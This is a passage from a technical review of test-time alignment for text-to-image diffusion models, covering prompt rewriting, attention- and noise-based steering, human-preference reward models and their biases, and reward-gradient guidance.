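Across combinations of language model and image model, DSG rose by about 11 percentage points on 2,000 everyday captions from the COCO dataset. The average started at about 87%, so it could rise by at most about 13 points. On 185 harder prompts from PartiPrompts, DSG rose by 20 to 25 points.

Most of that gain came from trying many prompts rather than from the feedback. As a baseline, Mañas and colleagues had the language model write 150 paraphrases without seeing any scores, and kept the best. This gained 10.5 to 10.7 points on COCO and 19 to 22 on PartiPrompts, so the feedback added at most about three points. Some of the gain, both with and without feedback, is probably luck, because they used the same score to choose the winning prompt and to measure its improvement.

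The feedback does seem to help when choosing from many images. Mañas and colleagues also generated 600 images per prompt with each method and kept the most consistent ones. OPT2I gave the best selection, while the unguided paraphrases did worse than the user's own wording, perhaps because some had drifted from what the user meant.

OPT2I is also limited by errors in the score it optimises. For "four teacups surrounding a kettle", all the optimised prompts reached a perfect DSG score even though the images had the wrong number of teacups. The method is slow too, taking about 10 minutes per prompt on a V100 GPU for COCO captions and 28 minutes for PartiPrompts. However, it needs no access to the image model's internals, so it works even on models available only through an API.

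### Copying and scaling attention maps

Rewriting a prompt changes a particular word's effect on the image only indirectly. Cross-attention maps, which show where each word influences the image, allow more precise control.

*Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) edits images by reusing cross-attention maps, because an image's layout depends on them. The method runs two generations side by side, one with the original prompt and one with an edited prompt, and copies maps from the first into the second at each step. If the edit changes "cat" to "fox", the model uses the map for "cat" when it generates the fox, so the fox appears in roughly the same place.

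The survey *Attention in Diffusion Model* (2025) describes two further edits. A user can add a phrase to the prompt, and the new words get their own attention maps alongside the copied ones. A user can multiply one word's map by a number, for example to make a scene more or less snowy.

Multiplying a word's attention map strengthens the word's effect only where it already has one, so it won't add a missing frog if no part of the image is turning into one. *Attend-and-Excite* reports that, for prompts naming two animals, this kind of re-weighting gave a similarity of 0.771 between the prompts and automatic captions of the resulting images. Unmodified Stable Diffusion scored 0.767 on a larger set of such prompts, so re-weighting had little effect.

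### Attend-and-Excite

Attend-and-Excite changes the noisy image x_t itself, so that a neglected word gains a place in it. The user, or a program that picks out nouns, first marks the subject words, such as "cat" and "frog". Each denoising step then runs as follows:

1. Run the network on x_t and average its cross-attention maps at a resolution of 16 by 16. Leave out the marker that begins every prompt, which always draws a lot of attention, and rescale the other words' weights to add up to one at each position.
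2. Smooth the map of each subject word and find its highest value, or peak.
3. Take the word with the lowest peak and compute the loss L = 1 − peak.
4. Move x_t a short way in the direction that reduces the loss: x_t ← x_t − η_t · ∇L, where η_t is the step size.
5. Run the network again on the new x_t and take an ordinary denoising step.

If "cat" peaks at 0.7 and "frog" at 0.2, the loss is 0.8 and the update is meant only to raise the peak for "frog". If that peak later exceeds the one for "cat", the next update targets "cat". The model's weights and the prompt's vectors stay fixed, but the maps change because the network computes each position's query from x_t.

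The updates stop after 25 of the 50 steps, because by then the objects have settled into place and later updates mostly added artefacts. A single update per step is sometimes too weak, so at steps 0, 10 and 20 the method can repeat it up to 20 times, until every subject word has a peak of at least 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively. Raising the threshold in stages helps keep x_t close to the noisy images that the network can handle.

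The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 276 prompts, built from 12 animals, 12 objects and 11 colours, with 64 images per prompt. An image of a cat alone can get a high CLIP similarity to "a cat and a dog", so the experimenters also scored each subject separately and kept the lower score. Attend-and-Excite improved this score by at least 7% over Stable Diffusion on every type of prompt. The experimenters also compared each prompt with an automatic caption of the image, and asked 65 people which of four methods produced the best match for each of 30 prompts.

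| Prompt | Caption similarity, Stable Diffusion | Caption similarity, Attend-and-Excite | Votes, Stable Diffusion | Votes, Attend-and-Excite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 0.767 | 0.806 | 2% | 91% |
| An animal and a coloured object | 0.793 | 0.830 | 14% | 78% |
| Two coloured objects | 0.765 | 0.811 | 6% | 77% |

The remaining votes went to two earlier methods for the same problem. The gains in similarity look small compared with the votes, probably because a caption that mentions only the cat is still fairly similar to a prompt about a cat and a frog. On 40 more complex prompts, many with three or more subjects, CLIP similarity rose from 0.338 to 0.351.

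Colours also appeared on the right objects more often, although the loss has no term for colour. The text encoder mixes some of "blue" into the vector for "cat", so increasing the image's attention to "cat" also brings in more blue.

A high attention peak does not guarantee that the object is in the image. In an experiment without smoothing, attention for the word "crown" peaked very high on a small patch of a rabbit's head, although the picture contained no complete crown. Attention for "dog" similarly peaked on a vaguely dog-like silhouette. This resembles reward hacking, except that the score comes from inside the model. Smoothing helps because one small patch of high attention is no longer enough, but the loss still doesn't measure whether the object is present.

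The method also can't enforce relations such as "in front of", because a peak counts the same wherever it is. Unusual combinations, such as an elephant in a sombrero, can look more like paintings than photographs. On an A100 GPU, the method increased the time per image from 5.6 seconds to 9.7, or to about 15 for prompts that needed repeated updates.

### Using attention to improve the starting noise

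Attend-and-Excite has to change x_t enough to create the missing object without ruining the image, and the right step size depends on the starting noise. *InitNO* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) avoids much of this problem by adjusting only the starting noise x_T. A typical half-finished image has no simple description, but the entries of typical starting noise are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so we can measure how far an adjustment has moved x_T from typical noise.

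InitNO runs the first denoising step and computes two scores. One is the same loss as in Attend-and-Excite. The other uses self-attention maps, which show how much each position in the image draws on every other position. For each pair of subject words, InitNO finds the two positions where the words peak, takes the self-attention maps S_1 and S_2 of those positions, and computes

conflict = Σ min(S_1, S_2) / Σ (S_1 + S_2)

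The result is 0 if the maps do not overlap and 0.5 if they are identical. A large overlap means that two subjects may merge, as when an apple and a pear become one fruit. InitNO accepts the noise if the attention loss is below 0.2 and the conflict is below 0.3. If each map adds up to one, a conflict of 0.3 means that the maps share 60% of their weight, so the conflict test is not very strict.

When noise fails either test, InitNO replaces it with μ + σ · x_T and adjusts μ and σ by gradient descent, starting from 0 and 1. A KL term, with 500 times the weight of the two scores, keeps the new noise close to a standard Gaussian. Without it, some images came out distorted. After 50 unsuccessful updates, InitNO draws fresh noise and repeats the process, for up to five rounds. If every round fails, it uses the best noise it has found. Either ordinary sampling or Attend-and-Excite can then generate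 the image from the chosen noise.

Guo and colleagues asked 12 people with experience in image processing to choose the best image from seven methods, with 20 questions each. InitNO got 63% of the votes, Attend-and-Excite 14% and plain Stable Diffusion 4%, though 12 specialists are a narrow group. Generation with InitNO took 18.9 seconds per image on a V100, up from 8.3.

Noise that passes both tests can still produce a bad image. Sundaram, Pal and colleagues (2024), in *CoCoNO*, show one InitNO image that is missing a rabbit and another in which a dolphin has the face and fins of a turtle. They propose two different attention losses, so they still use attention to measure success.

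### Noise that survives a round trip

Qi, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Noises Are Created Equally*, judge starting noise by how closely it can be recovered from the image it produces, rather than by attention. A deterministic sampler can run backwards, turning a finished image into noise by adding the network's predicted noise at each step. The recovered noise x_T′ differs a little from the original x_T because each backward step has to use a prediction made at a slightly lower noise level. Qi and colleagues define inversion stability as the cosine similarity between x_T and x_T′, and propose that more stable noise makes better images. They say they have no theoretical explanation for this.

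The simplest way to use noise stability is to select a seed with it. One experiment generated images from 100 random seeds with SDXL-turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), and kept the seed with the most stable noise. People preferred its images about 56% or 57% of the time, but the comparison was with the least stable of the 100 seeds, so the advantage over an ordinary random seed is probably smaller. The compute is also hard to justify, because this method requires generating all 100 images and then inverting them, when a reward model could score the finished images directly.

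Optimising the noise worked better. Qi and colleagues started from one random seed and made 100 small updates to increase its stability. Each update treats the reconstruction x_T′ as fixed and in effect moves the noise a little towards it. With SDXL, people preferred the resulting image to the one from the original noise in 69% of cases on Pick-a-Pic prompts and 72.5% on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts. HPS v2, a reward model that predicts human preferences, scored the optimised version higher in 87% and 88% of cases, respectively. This is a held-out test because the method never optimises HPS v2.

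Making a single picture takes 100 generations and 100 inversions. Most of the experiments used only 10 denoising steps for SDXL, and the benefit was greatest with very few steps.

### Z-Sampling

Bai, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Zigzag Diffusion Sampling*, also go back and forth between image and noise, but only one step at a time. They had noticed that some starting noise produces flowers even without a prompt, and that the same noise makes better pictures when the prompt does ask for flowers. Their method, Z-Sampling, tries to put this kind of information into the noisy image during generation:

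1. Denoise x_t to x_{t−1} with strong classifier-free guidance (w = 5.5 for SDXL).
2. Take x_{t−1} back to noise level t with no guidance (w = 0), by adding the network's predicted noise.
3. Denoise the result again with strong guidance, and continue from there.

If both directions used the same guidance, the second step would roughly undo the first and return the original x_t. With weaker guidance on the way back, some of the prompt's influence remains. To a good approximation, the change in x_t is proportional to

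(w_1 − w_2) · (ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅))

where w_1 is the guidance strength for denoising and w_2 the strength for going back. The noisy image moves towards the prompt without becoming any cleaner. In one example, the attention map for "dog" was sharper after this detour, even very early in generation.

Bai and colleagues argue that repeating the detour at every step adds more information about the prompt than inverting the finished image once. Part of their proof assumes that the sum of the squared gains is at least as large as the square of their sum, which is not true in general. For two gains of 1, the sum of the squares is 2 and the square of the sum is 4. The claim can still be true if, as they suggest, gains from different steps would otherwise cancel. The case for Z-Sampling therefore depends on its experiments.

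With DreamShaper-xl-v2-turbo, a model that needs only four steps, images from Z-Sampling scored higher on HPS v2 than images from ordinary sampling for up to 94% of prompts. Z-Sampling also improved a model that had already been trained on human preferences with Diffusion-DPO.

A full detour takes five network evaluations per sampling step, two for each of the two guided denoising passes and one for the unguided step back between them. Ordinary guided sampling takes two, so the detour needs 2.5 times the computation for the same number of steps. With fewer steps, Z-Sampling matched the best result of standard sampling in 36% less time.

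Z-Sampling uses no external reward. Its inputs are the prompt, the two guidance strengths, the number of steps and the number of detours. Bai and colleagues used HPS v2 and other reward models only to evaluate the finished images.

### Which methods carry over to newer models

Attend-and-Excite and InitNO depend on the design of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They read cross-attention maps at one resolution, and their thresholds suit that model. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX are transformers in which text and image positions all attend to one another in the same layers. To use either method on these models, a developer would have to work out which part of the joint attention corresponds to a word's cross-attention map and set new thresholds.

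Z-Sampling is easier to transfer to other models because it needs only guidance and a sampler that can run backwards. Bai and colleagues applied it to older Stable Diffusion versions and to Hunyuan-DiT, a transformer-based diffusion model.

Prompt rewriting works on any model that accepts text, but the changes a rewriter makes may not suit a new model. *VisualPrompter* (2025) retested the rewriter Promptist on several generators and found that it raised CLIP scores with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the newer Janus-Pro but lowered them with others. VisualPrompter uses feedback from the images and has a large language model choose style words that fit each prompt's content. Its prompts got the highest CLIP scores on every generator in the comparison. *Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) keeps Promptist's reward but trains the rewriter to find a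 wider range of good prompts.

Such rewriting can still help when the image model has a better text encoder. Hao and colleagues blame part of the original problem on the small encoder in Stable Diffusion. Mañas and colleagues also tested an image model with a much larger encoder. It followed users' prompts more closely, yet OPT2I's biggest gain, 24.9 points, was on that model.

### Where the line between implicit and explicit falls

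The labels that Liu and colleagues give these methods do not always fit what the methods do.

| Method | What directs the search or sampling | External score for each request? | Label in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promptist | A rewriter trained in advance on CLIP and aesthetic scores | No | Implicit |
| OPT2I | DSG or CLIP scores of trial images | Yes | Implicit |
| Attend-and-Excite | The weakest subject word's attention peak | No | Implicit |
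| InitNO | Attention peaks and overlap between subjects | No | Implicit |
| Inversion stability | Similarity between noise and its reconstruction | No | Implicit |
| Z-Sampling | The gap between strong and weak guidance | No | Explicit |

Liu and colleagues misclassify OPT2I and Z-Sampling. OPT2I is explicit because it uses an external score to choose the best wording for each request, although the user can then draw more images from the winning prompt without the score. Z-Sampling is implicit. Liu and colleagues may have grouped it with explicit methods because it changes the trajectory, as many reward-guided samplers do. The mistake is odd, since several of them also worked on Z-Sampling.

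Implicit guidance should be defined by where its information comes from rather than by the lack of an explicit objective, because Attend-and-Excite, InitNO and noise optimisation all minimise a loss. Their losses use only the image model's own attention or noise predictions, whereas a reward model adds an outside judgement. These methods therefore don't require training a reward model or running one during generation. Reward models can also be used to evaluate their results fairly independently, which isn't possible when a method has already optimised the same score.

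But an internal loss can measure only what the image model already computes. An attention map can show that no part of the picture corresponds to "dog", but not which of two correct pictures of a cat and a dog people would prefer, or whether the colours are too bright for a particular user. Promptist does reflect some outside preferences, but Hao and colleagues fixed them during training, so they are the same for every request. Changing the preferences for each request requires some way to score images against them.

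## Reward models and the move to explicit guidance

Reward models provide such a score. The first widely used ones for generated images appeared in 2022 and 2023. They were trained on different people's judgments, and most are better at scoring how an image looks than how well it matches the prompt.

### Learning a score from pairwise choices

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person sees a prompt c and two images and picks one. Call the chosen image x_w and the rejected one x_l. The Bradley–Terry model, which DPO also relies on, gives the probability of that choice as

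P = σ(r(x_w, c) − r(x_l, c))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Training adjusts the network to reduce −log P, averaged over all the recorded choices.

Suppose a half-trained network gives two pictures of a lighthouse scores of 0.4 and 1.0, and the person picks the first. The formula gives that choice a probability of σ(−0.6), or 0.35, so the loss is 1.04. The update raises the first score and lowers the second, in proportion to 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. Once the scores have swapped, the probability is 0.65, the loss is 0.44, and further updates are about half as strong.

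If ten people judge the pair and seven pick the first picture, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log(7/3), or about 0.85. The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one image over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. A small blemish that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a major change of style that divides people evenly.

People compare only images made for the same prompt, so training does not determine how scores for different prompts relate. This matters little for steering, which also compares images for one prompt.

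### The scorers of 2022 and 2023

The LAION aesthetic predictor came first and was not trained on comparisons. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes training it to predict how people rate an image on a scale from 1 to 10. The data for version 2 include ratings of 176,000 AI-generated images, 15,000 logos, and 250,000 photographs from the website DPChallenge. The predictor is a linear function of the image's CLIP vector and never receives the prompt, so its score does not depend on whether the image matches the prompt. The developers of Stable Diffusion 1 trained the model on images that this predictor had scored at 5 or more. Steering the model with the same predictor therefore reinforces preferences that had already shaped its training data.

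Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined that taste by scoring 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. About 97% of the images that scored at least 6 came from five of the museum's 19 departments. None of the 6,191 images from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania scored that high. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of this gap. In a second collection, mostly of modern art, the median score was 7.09 for Edouard Cortès and 5.17 for Salvador Dalí. They also found that web images with captions mentioning women were more likely than average to score 6.5 or higher, while those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely to. The human ratings came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts.

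ImageReward was the first general-purpose model of human preferences for generated images. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) took prompts and images from DiffusionDB. Annotators from a data annotation company rated each image for match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine images for each prompt. The rankings yielded 136,892 pairs of images from 8,878 prompts. ImageReward predicted 65.1% of the annotators' choices on its test prompts, about the same as the 65.3% rate at which two annotators agreed with each other.

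ImageReward was trained on prompts from DiffusionDB, which reflect a narrow range of what people want. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found that about 15% of DiffusionDB's prompts include the name of the illustrator Greg Rutkowski and 28.5% include "artstation", an art website.

In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) instead collected choices from people making pictures for themselves. Their web app showed two images for the user's prompt, recorded a choice or a tie, and replaced the rejected image with a new one. They fine-tuned CLIP on 583,747 of these examples, from 4,375 users, to produce a scorer called PickScore.

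PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy on the test set, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, which benefits from half-points for ties. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, but their experts were friends and colleagues who did not know what the user had in mind. Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that PickScore sometimes picks the prettier image over the one that follows the prompt. Liu and colleagues add that the app's users chose to take part and may not represent other people. Wu and colleagues found that 35% of examples in the data use a prompt that appears more than 50 times, although PickScore's training gives repeated prompts less weight.

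HPS v2, Wu and colleagues' scorer, is also a fine-tuned CLIP. They employed 57 people, who made 798,090 choices among images from nine generators and real photographs. To reduce the bias towards certain styles, they had ChatGPT rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts as plain sentences. HPS v2 predicted 83.3% of choices on its own test set. Its limitations include the small number of annotators and a lack of logos and graphic design. The annotators' guidelines also let a clear advantage in beauty and fidelity outweigh a closer match with the prompt, so some preference for looks over accuracy is deliberate.

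### Vision-language models as scorers

Newer scorers build on vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on HPDv3, a larger dataset of 1.17 million comparisons. It covers newer generators and high-quality photographs, and includes choices made by users of the image generator Midjourney. For the other comparisons, 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair. Each annotator first had to match professional artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 test pairs.

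HPSv3 outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each image rather than a single number. Training averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the score distributions of the two images being compared, so that doubtful labels have less influence. This raised accuracy on Pick-a-Pic from 70.6% to 72.8% but made little difference on the two HPD test sets.

The dataset has its own biases. Ma, Shui and colleagues selected the photographs with an aesthetic predictor, so an older model's scores helped define what counts as high quality. Apart from the Midjourney data, they trained only on pairs with more than 95% confidence among annotators. This removes noise, but also many of the pairs on which people's tastes differ.

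Other projects change who judges the images. Liu and colleagues describe VP-Score, which was trained on 1.2 million judgements by GPT-4 Vision and fairly closely matched scorers trained on human choices. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) used about 5 million human votes on images from more than 100 generators, taken from the public leaderboard Arena. Because this score does not explicitly check images against the prompt, the developers combined it with separate scores for missing content and unwanted additions. *RubricRM* (2026) has a vision-language model judge images against a rubric, a list of criteria that changes with the request.

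### How much the accuracy figures mean

Ma, Shui and colleagues compared the main scorers on four test sets:

| Scorer | HPDv3 test | HPD v2 test | Pick-a-Pic test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 59.9% | 76.8% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
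| HPS v2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 72.8% | 66.8% |

These numbers depend at least as much on the image pairs as on the scorers. The HPD v2 test set includes images from older generators, which are easy to reject. Its annotators agreed 93% of the time when comparing GLIDE, an early model, with Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 65% when comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. The LAION predictor, which does not use the prompt, gets 77% of the HPD v2 test pairs right but does no better than chance on Pick-a-Pic.

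Test-time alignment normally compares images that one generator made for one prompt. The ImageReward test is closest to this, because all its images come from Stable Diffusion. On that test, even HPSv3 is right only two-thirds of the time. Such a score can still help a steering method, since a scorer probably makes fewer mistakes when images differ greatly in quality. But small increases in reward are weak evidence that people would prefer the image.

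The older scorers are also less accurate on newer pictures. PickScore and HPS v2 are about 65% accurate on HPDv3. Published figures for the same scorer and test can differ by several points. Liu and colleagues list HPS v2 at 67.4% on Pick-a-Pic, compared with 63.8% in the table above.

### GenEval and the parts of a prompt that scorers miss

GenEval measures whether an image contains what the prompt specifies, regardless of its visual quality. The prompts are short and checkable, such as a certain number of objects, two objects in particular colours, or one object to the left of another. An object detector finds the objects in the generated image, and a program passes the image only if they match the prompt. GenEval doesn't measure style or mood, and detector errors cause errors in the results.

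Preference scorers do poorly on this sort of check. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each scorer one image with two descriptions, one of them wrong, and counted how often the right description scored higher. On a test of positions, ImageReward was right 52% of the time, PickScore 51% and HPS v2 50%, where guessing gives 50%. HPSv3 reached 86%. The first three scorers, all from 2023, did much better when the wrong description added something not in the picture. ImageReward was right 96% of the time in those cases.

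Fan and colleagues had earlier found ImageReward to be 80% accurate on prompts about location, which seems to contradict this. But they tested it on pairs of generated images, and one image in a pair may have lacked an object or looked worse. Su and colleagues kept the image fixed and varied only the description, so their result is better evidence of whether ImageReward can distinguish left from right. It cannot, so steering with this score will not reliably put a blue cat to the left of a red dog.

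Su and colleagues blame the training data. The two images in a preference pair usually differ in style, flaws and content all at once, so a model can predict most choices from appearance alone. They report that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, got 97% on the position test, and conclude that preference training weakened HPSv3's abilities. They describe Qwen2.5-VL-7B as HPSv3's starting point, but Ma, Shui and colleagues say they started from the older Qwen2-VL-7B, so some of the gap may come from the difference between versions. Still, a smaller model that Su and colleagues themselves trained on preferences also got worse at these tests, which supports their broader conclusion.

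To fix this, they add training pairs that share an image but have different descriptions. In best-of-N selection, the resulting scorer beat the other rewards on GenEval by 4.0% on average, although HPSv3 was trained on six times as many preference pairs.

### Why reward-guided methods spread

Unlike implicit methods, a reward can express an arbitrary preference, such as one user's taste in portraits. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026), for example, used the anonymous user labels in Pick-a-Pic to fit separate rewards for 631 people.

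Good general-purpose rewards also became available quickly. Researchers mostly had CLIP similarity and the LAION predictor until ImageReward, PickScore and HPS v2 appeared between April and June 2023, all with public code and data. By May 2023, Kirstain and colleagues had shown that people preferred the image PickScore selected from a batch to an ordinary one 71% of the time.

Classifier guidance, the original way to steer with an outside network, uses a classifier trained on noisy images. Xu and colleagues point out that this does not suit human preferences, because people can judge only finished images. Scoring the predicted clean image x̂_0 avoids this problem but works poorly in the early denoising steps. When Xu and colleagues tracked ImageReward scores over 40 steps, every image scored low during the first 15, and the scores clearly separated good images from bad ones only after step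 30.

A scorer takes only a picture and a prompt as input, so developers can move it between generators without the adjustments that attention methods require. *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scorer, HPS v2, to steer Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3. Although the scorer is easy to reuse, its judgement carries over less well, as the lower accuracy on HPDv3 shows.

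Researchers then developed sampling methods that use the reward score but not its gradient. These methods allowed test-time alignment with black-box rewards, including those based on object detectors, file size and vision-language models that produce text output. Liu and colleagues list several such methods, most of which generate multiple candidates or trajectories and favour the better ones.

Language models influenced the field twice. PickScore's training objective closely follows that of the reward model in InstructGPT, which had earlier aligned a language model with human feedback. Later, language models improved when developers let them use more computation per answer, and the 2025 study of inference-time scaling by Ma, Tong and colleagues explored the same idea for diffusion models. The second influence came too late to start the move to explicit rewards, but it probably sped it up.

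### Testing the story of an evolution

Liu and colleagues write that test-time alignment "rapidly evolved" from implicit strategies to explicit ones, which fits the dates only if the history starts in 2022. Zhang and colleagues date classifier guidance to 2021 and classifier-free guidance to 2022, and note that the latter is now more widely used. The field therefore began with an external network guiding each step, replaced it with a comparison between two of the model's own predictions, and then brought external networks back as reward models. These reward models differed from the early classifiers mainly in the source of the signal, since they predicted what people would choose instead of recognising categories of object.

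Implicit and explicit methods also developed side by side. Attend-and-Excite appeared in 2023, the same year as the public reward models and universal guidance. InitNO, inversion stability and Z-Sampling all came in 2024, when researchers already had several good scorers. So explicit methods have become more common, but they have not replaced implicit ones.

Many explicit methods also use implicit guidance. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, keep using classifier-free guidance while they optimise a reward, and pull the result back towards the predictions made with that guidance.

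Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, combine the two more closely. Their starting point is a group of reward-free methods that deliberately damage the network's self-attention, obtain a worse prediction, and push the image away from it, much as classifier-free guidance pushes away from the prediction without a prompt. One of these methods, PAG, makes each image position attend only to itself, while another, SEG, blurs the attention. Neither kind of damage has anything to do with a chosen reward. RadAG instead uses the reward's gradient to find the change in attention that would lower the score fastest, makes that change, and pushes away from the result:

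v_guided = v + w · (v − v_worse)

Here v is the flow model's normal prediction, v_worse is the prediction with damaged attention, and w is the guidance strength. Jeon and Kim prove that, for a small enough change, this raises the reward of the predicted clean image. The push has the same form as in implicit guidance, but the reward determines its direction.

### Direct comparisons of the two kinds

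Liu and colleagues say that explicit rewards offer "more powerful and targeted control", but give no head-to-head results for this claim. Jeon and Kim do. They ran both kinds of method on two FLUX.2-klein models, with the same 5,000 captions and starting noise and four denoising steps. The explicit methods steered towards either PickScore or the LAION aesthetic score, and the other scores in each test were held out. These are some of the results for the smaller model:

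| Method | PickScore (target) | CLIP score (held out) | ImageReward (held out) | Aesthetic score (target) | ImageReward (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 22.89 | 26.46 | 1.071 | 5.29 | 1.071 |
| PAG (implicit) | 22.37 | 26.96 | 1.093 | 5.43 | 1.114 |
| SEG (implicit) | 21.74 | 26.94 | 0.993 | 5.46 | 1.145 |
| FreeDoM (explicit) | 24.21 | 26.66 | 1.107 | 6.15 | 1.026 |
| NoiseTilt (explicit) | 24.95 | 26.60 | 1.159 | 6.38 | 1.095 |
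| RadAG (explicit) | 25.29 | 26.77 | 1.195 | 6.52 | 1.107 |

The first three score columns come from the test targeting PickScore, and the last two come from the test targeting the aesthetic score.

The explicit methods offer more targeted control. Each raised the score it targeted, while the implicit methods PAG and SEG lowered PickScore. The definition of explicit guidance nearly guarantees this result, since only the explicit methods had access to the target score.

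It is less clear whether the explicit methods offer stronger control in general. With PickScore as the target, they also did best on ImageReward and HPS v2, which suggests a real improvement, although all three scorers were trained on similar kinds of choices. But PAG had the highest CLIP score on both models, so it may have followed the captions better. With the aesthetic score as the target, FreeDoM's ImageReward score fell below that of the unguided model, and SEG's was the highest. Across both models and both targets, an implicit method came first on four of the twelve held-out results.

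The comparison has limits that could favour either side. It covers only implicit methods that damage attention, leaving out prompt rewriting, Attend-and-Excite and noise selection. It also relies on automatic scores, some of which measure composition poorly. The explicit methods also take longer. On the smaller model, RadAG needed 1.86 seconds per image, compared with 0.61 without guidance, so a user could generate three unguided images in the same time.

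Zhang and colleagues compared using the same reward, HPS v2, before generation, through ReNeg's ready-made negative embedding, and during generation, through best-of-10 selection. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 400 prompts, ReNeg raised the HPS v2 score from 23.5 to 29.1, compared with 27.5 for best-of-10. But ReNeg lowered CLIPScore from 29.0 to 26.6, while best-of-10 raised it to 30.2. ReNeg needs far less computation because it makes only one image per request, but applying a single correction to all prompts seems to have made the images more attractive while making them match their prompts less closely.

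## Pushing each denoising step toward a higher reward

Gradient guidance uses the reward at every denoising step, whereas best-of-N uses it only after the images are finished. At each step, it computes how a small change to the noisy image x_t would change the reward, then moves x_t in the direction that raises it. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) did this with a classifier in place of a reward model, to generate images of a chosen class.

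### Classifier guidance

To draw class y, a sampler needs noisy images from p(x_t | y) rather than p(x_t). By Bayes' rule,

p(x_t | y) = p(x_t) · p(y | x_t) / p(y)

Take logarithms, then the gradient with respect to x_t. The denominator does not depend on x_t, so it disappears:

∇ log p(x_t | y) = ∇ log p(x_t) + ∇ log p(y | x_t)

The diffusion model already provides the first term on the right. Given a clean image x_0, the noisy image follows a Gaussian centred on √a_t · x_0 with variance 1 − a_t. It follows that ∇ log p(x_t) = −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − a_t) for a perfect network. A classifier provides the second term. The sampler then takes its ordinary step with an adjusted noise prediction:

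ε̃ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − s · √(1 − a_t) · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

At s = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and a larger s pushes samples more strongly toward the class. Dhariwal and Nichol describe the method as a way to trade diversity for fidelity. Classifier-free guidance makes the same trade as w increases.

The formula works for any reward if v_t(x_t)/α, the soft value divided by the temperature, takes the place of log p(y | x_t). *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (2023) uses a variant that aims for a particular reward y instead of the highest one. A network μ predicts the reward, and the method treats the probability of y as a bell curve around that prediction. The push becomes

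(y − μ(x_t)) / σ² · ∇μ(x_t)

where σ is the width of the curve. The push weakens as the predicted reward approaches y and reverses beyond it. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5, higher targets led to higher rewards.

The classifier has to score x_t, which is almost pure noise early on. A classifier trained on ordinary photographs gives no useful gradient for such an image, so classifier guidance needs one trained on noisy images. Ho and Salimans objected that this generally rules out ready-made classifiers. They also compared following a classifier's gradient to an adversarial attack, in which small, deliberately chosen changes to an image make a classifier mislabel it. A guided image may therefore get a high score for its class without looking more like it, and the same concern applies to reward models.

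### Scoring the predicted clean image

*Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* (2023) removes the need for special training by scoring the predicted clean image x̂_0, which looks much more like a picture than x_t does. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) uses the same idea to recover an image from an imperfect measurement of it, such as a blurred photograph. As Jeon and Kim explain, its objective is the likelihood of the measurement given x̂_0. With a reward in place of that likelihood, the update is

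x_{t−1} = (ordinary step from x_t) + η_t · ∇r(x̂_0)

where η_t sets the strength and the gradient is with respect to x_t. The formula uses r(x̂_0) as a stand-in for the soft value, which is least accurate in the early steps.

Since x̂_0 comes from the denoising network, the program has to apply the chain rule backwards through the reward model, the decoder and the whole network. The pass through the network has a benefit as well as a cost. For a perfect network, the derivative of x̂_0 with respect to x_t is proportional to the variance of the finished images that x_t could still become. Guidance at the strength that Bayes' rule prescribes therefore shifts x̂_0 by

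Var(x_0 | x_t) · ∇r(x̂_0) / α

where the gradient is now with respect to x̂_0. (For a whole image, the variance is a covariance matrix.) Guidance thus acts mainly on features that are still undecided. If every likely ending shows a cat, a reward for dogs barely moves the image.

The pixel from earlier is either black (−1) or white (+1) and has a noisy value of 0.5. In this example, the reward equals the pixel's brightness and α = 1. Late in generation, at a_t = 0.96, the pixel is almost certainly white, so the variance is close to zero and guidance does almost nothing. Early on, at a_t = 0.04, the prediction is 0.10 and the variance is 0.99, so guidance raises the prediction to 1.09, which is brighter than white. The exact tilt would change the odds of white from 55:45 to 90:10 and raise the prediction to only 0.80.

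Universal Guidance adds two refinements to this update. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) sets out the complete loop, which is the same for crystals as for pictures. With a reward as the objective, one step runs as follows:

1. Run the network on x_t and compute x̂_0.
2. Decode x̂_0, score it, and compute the gradient of the reward with respect to x_t.
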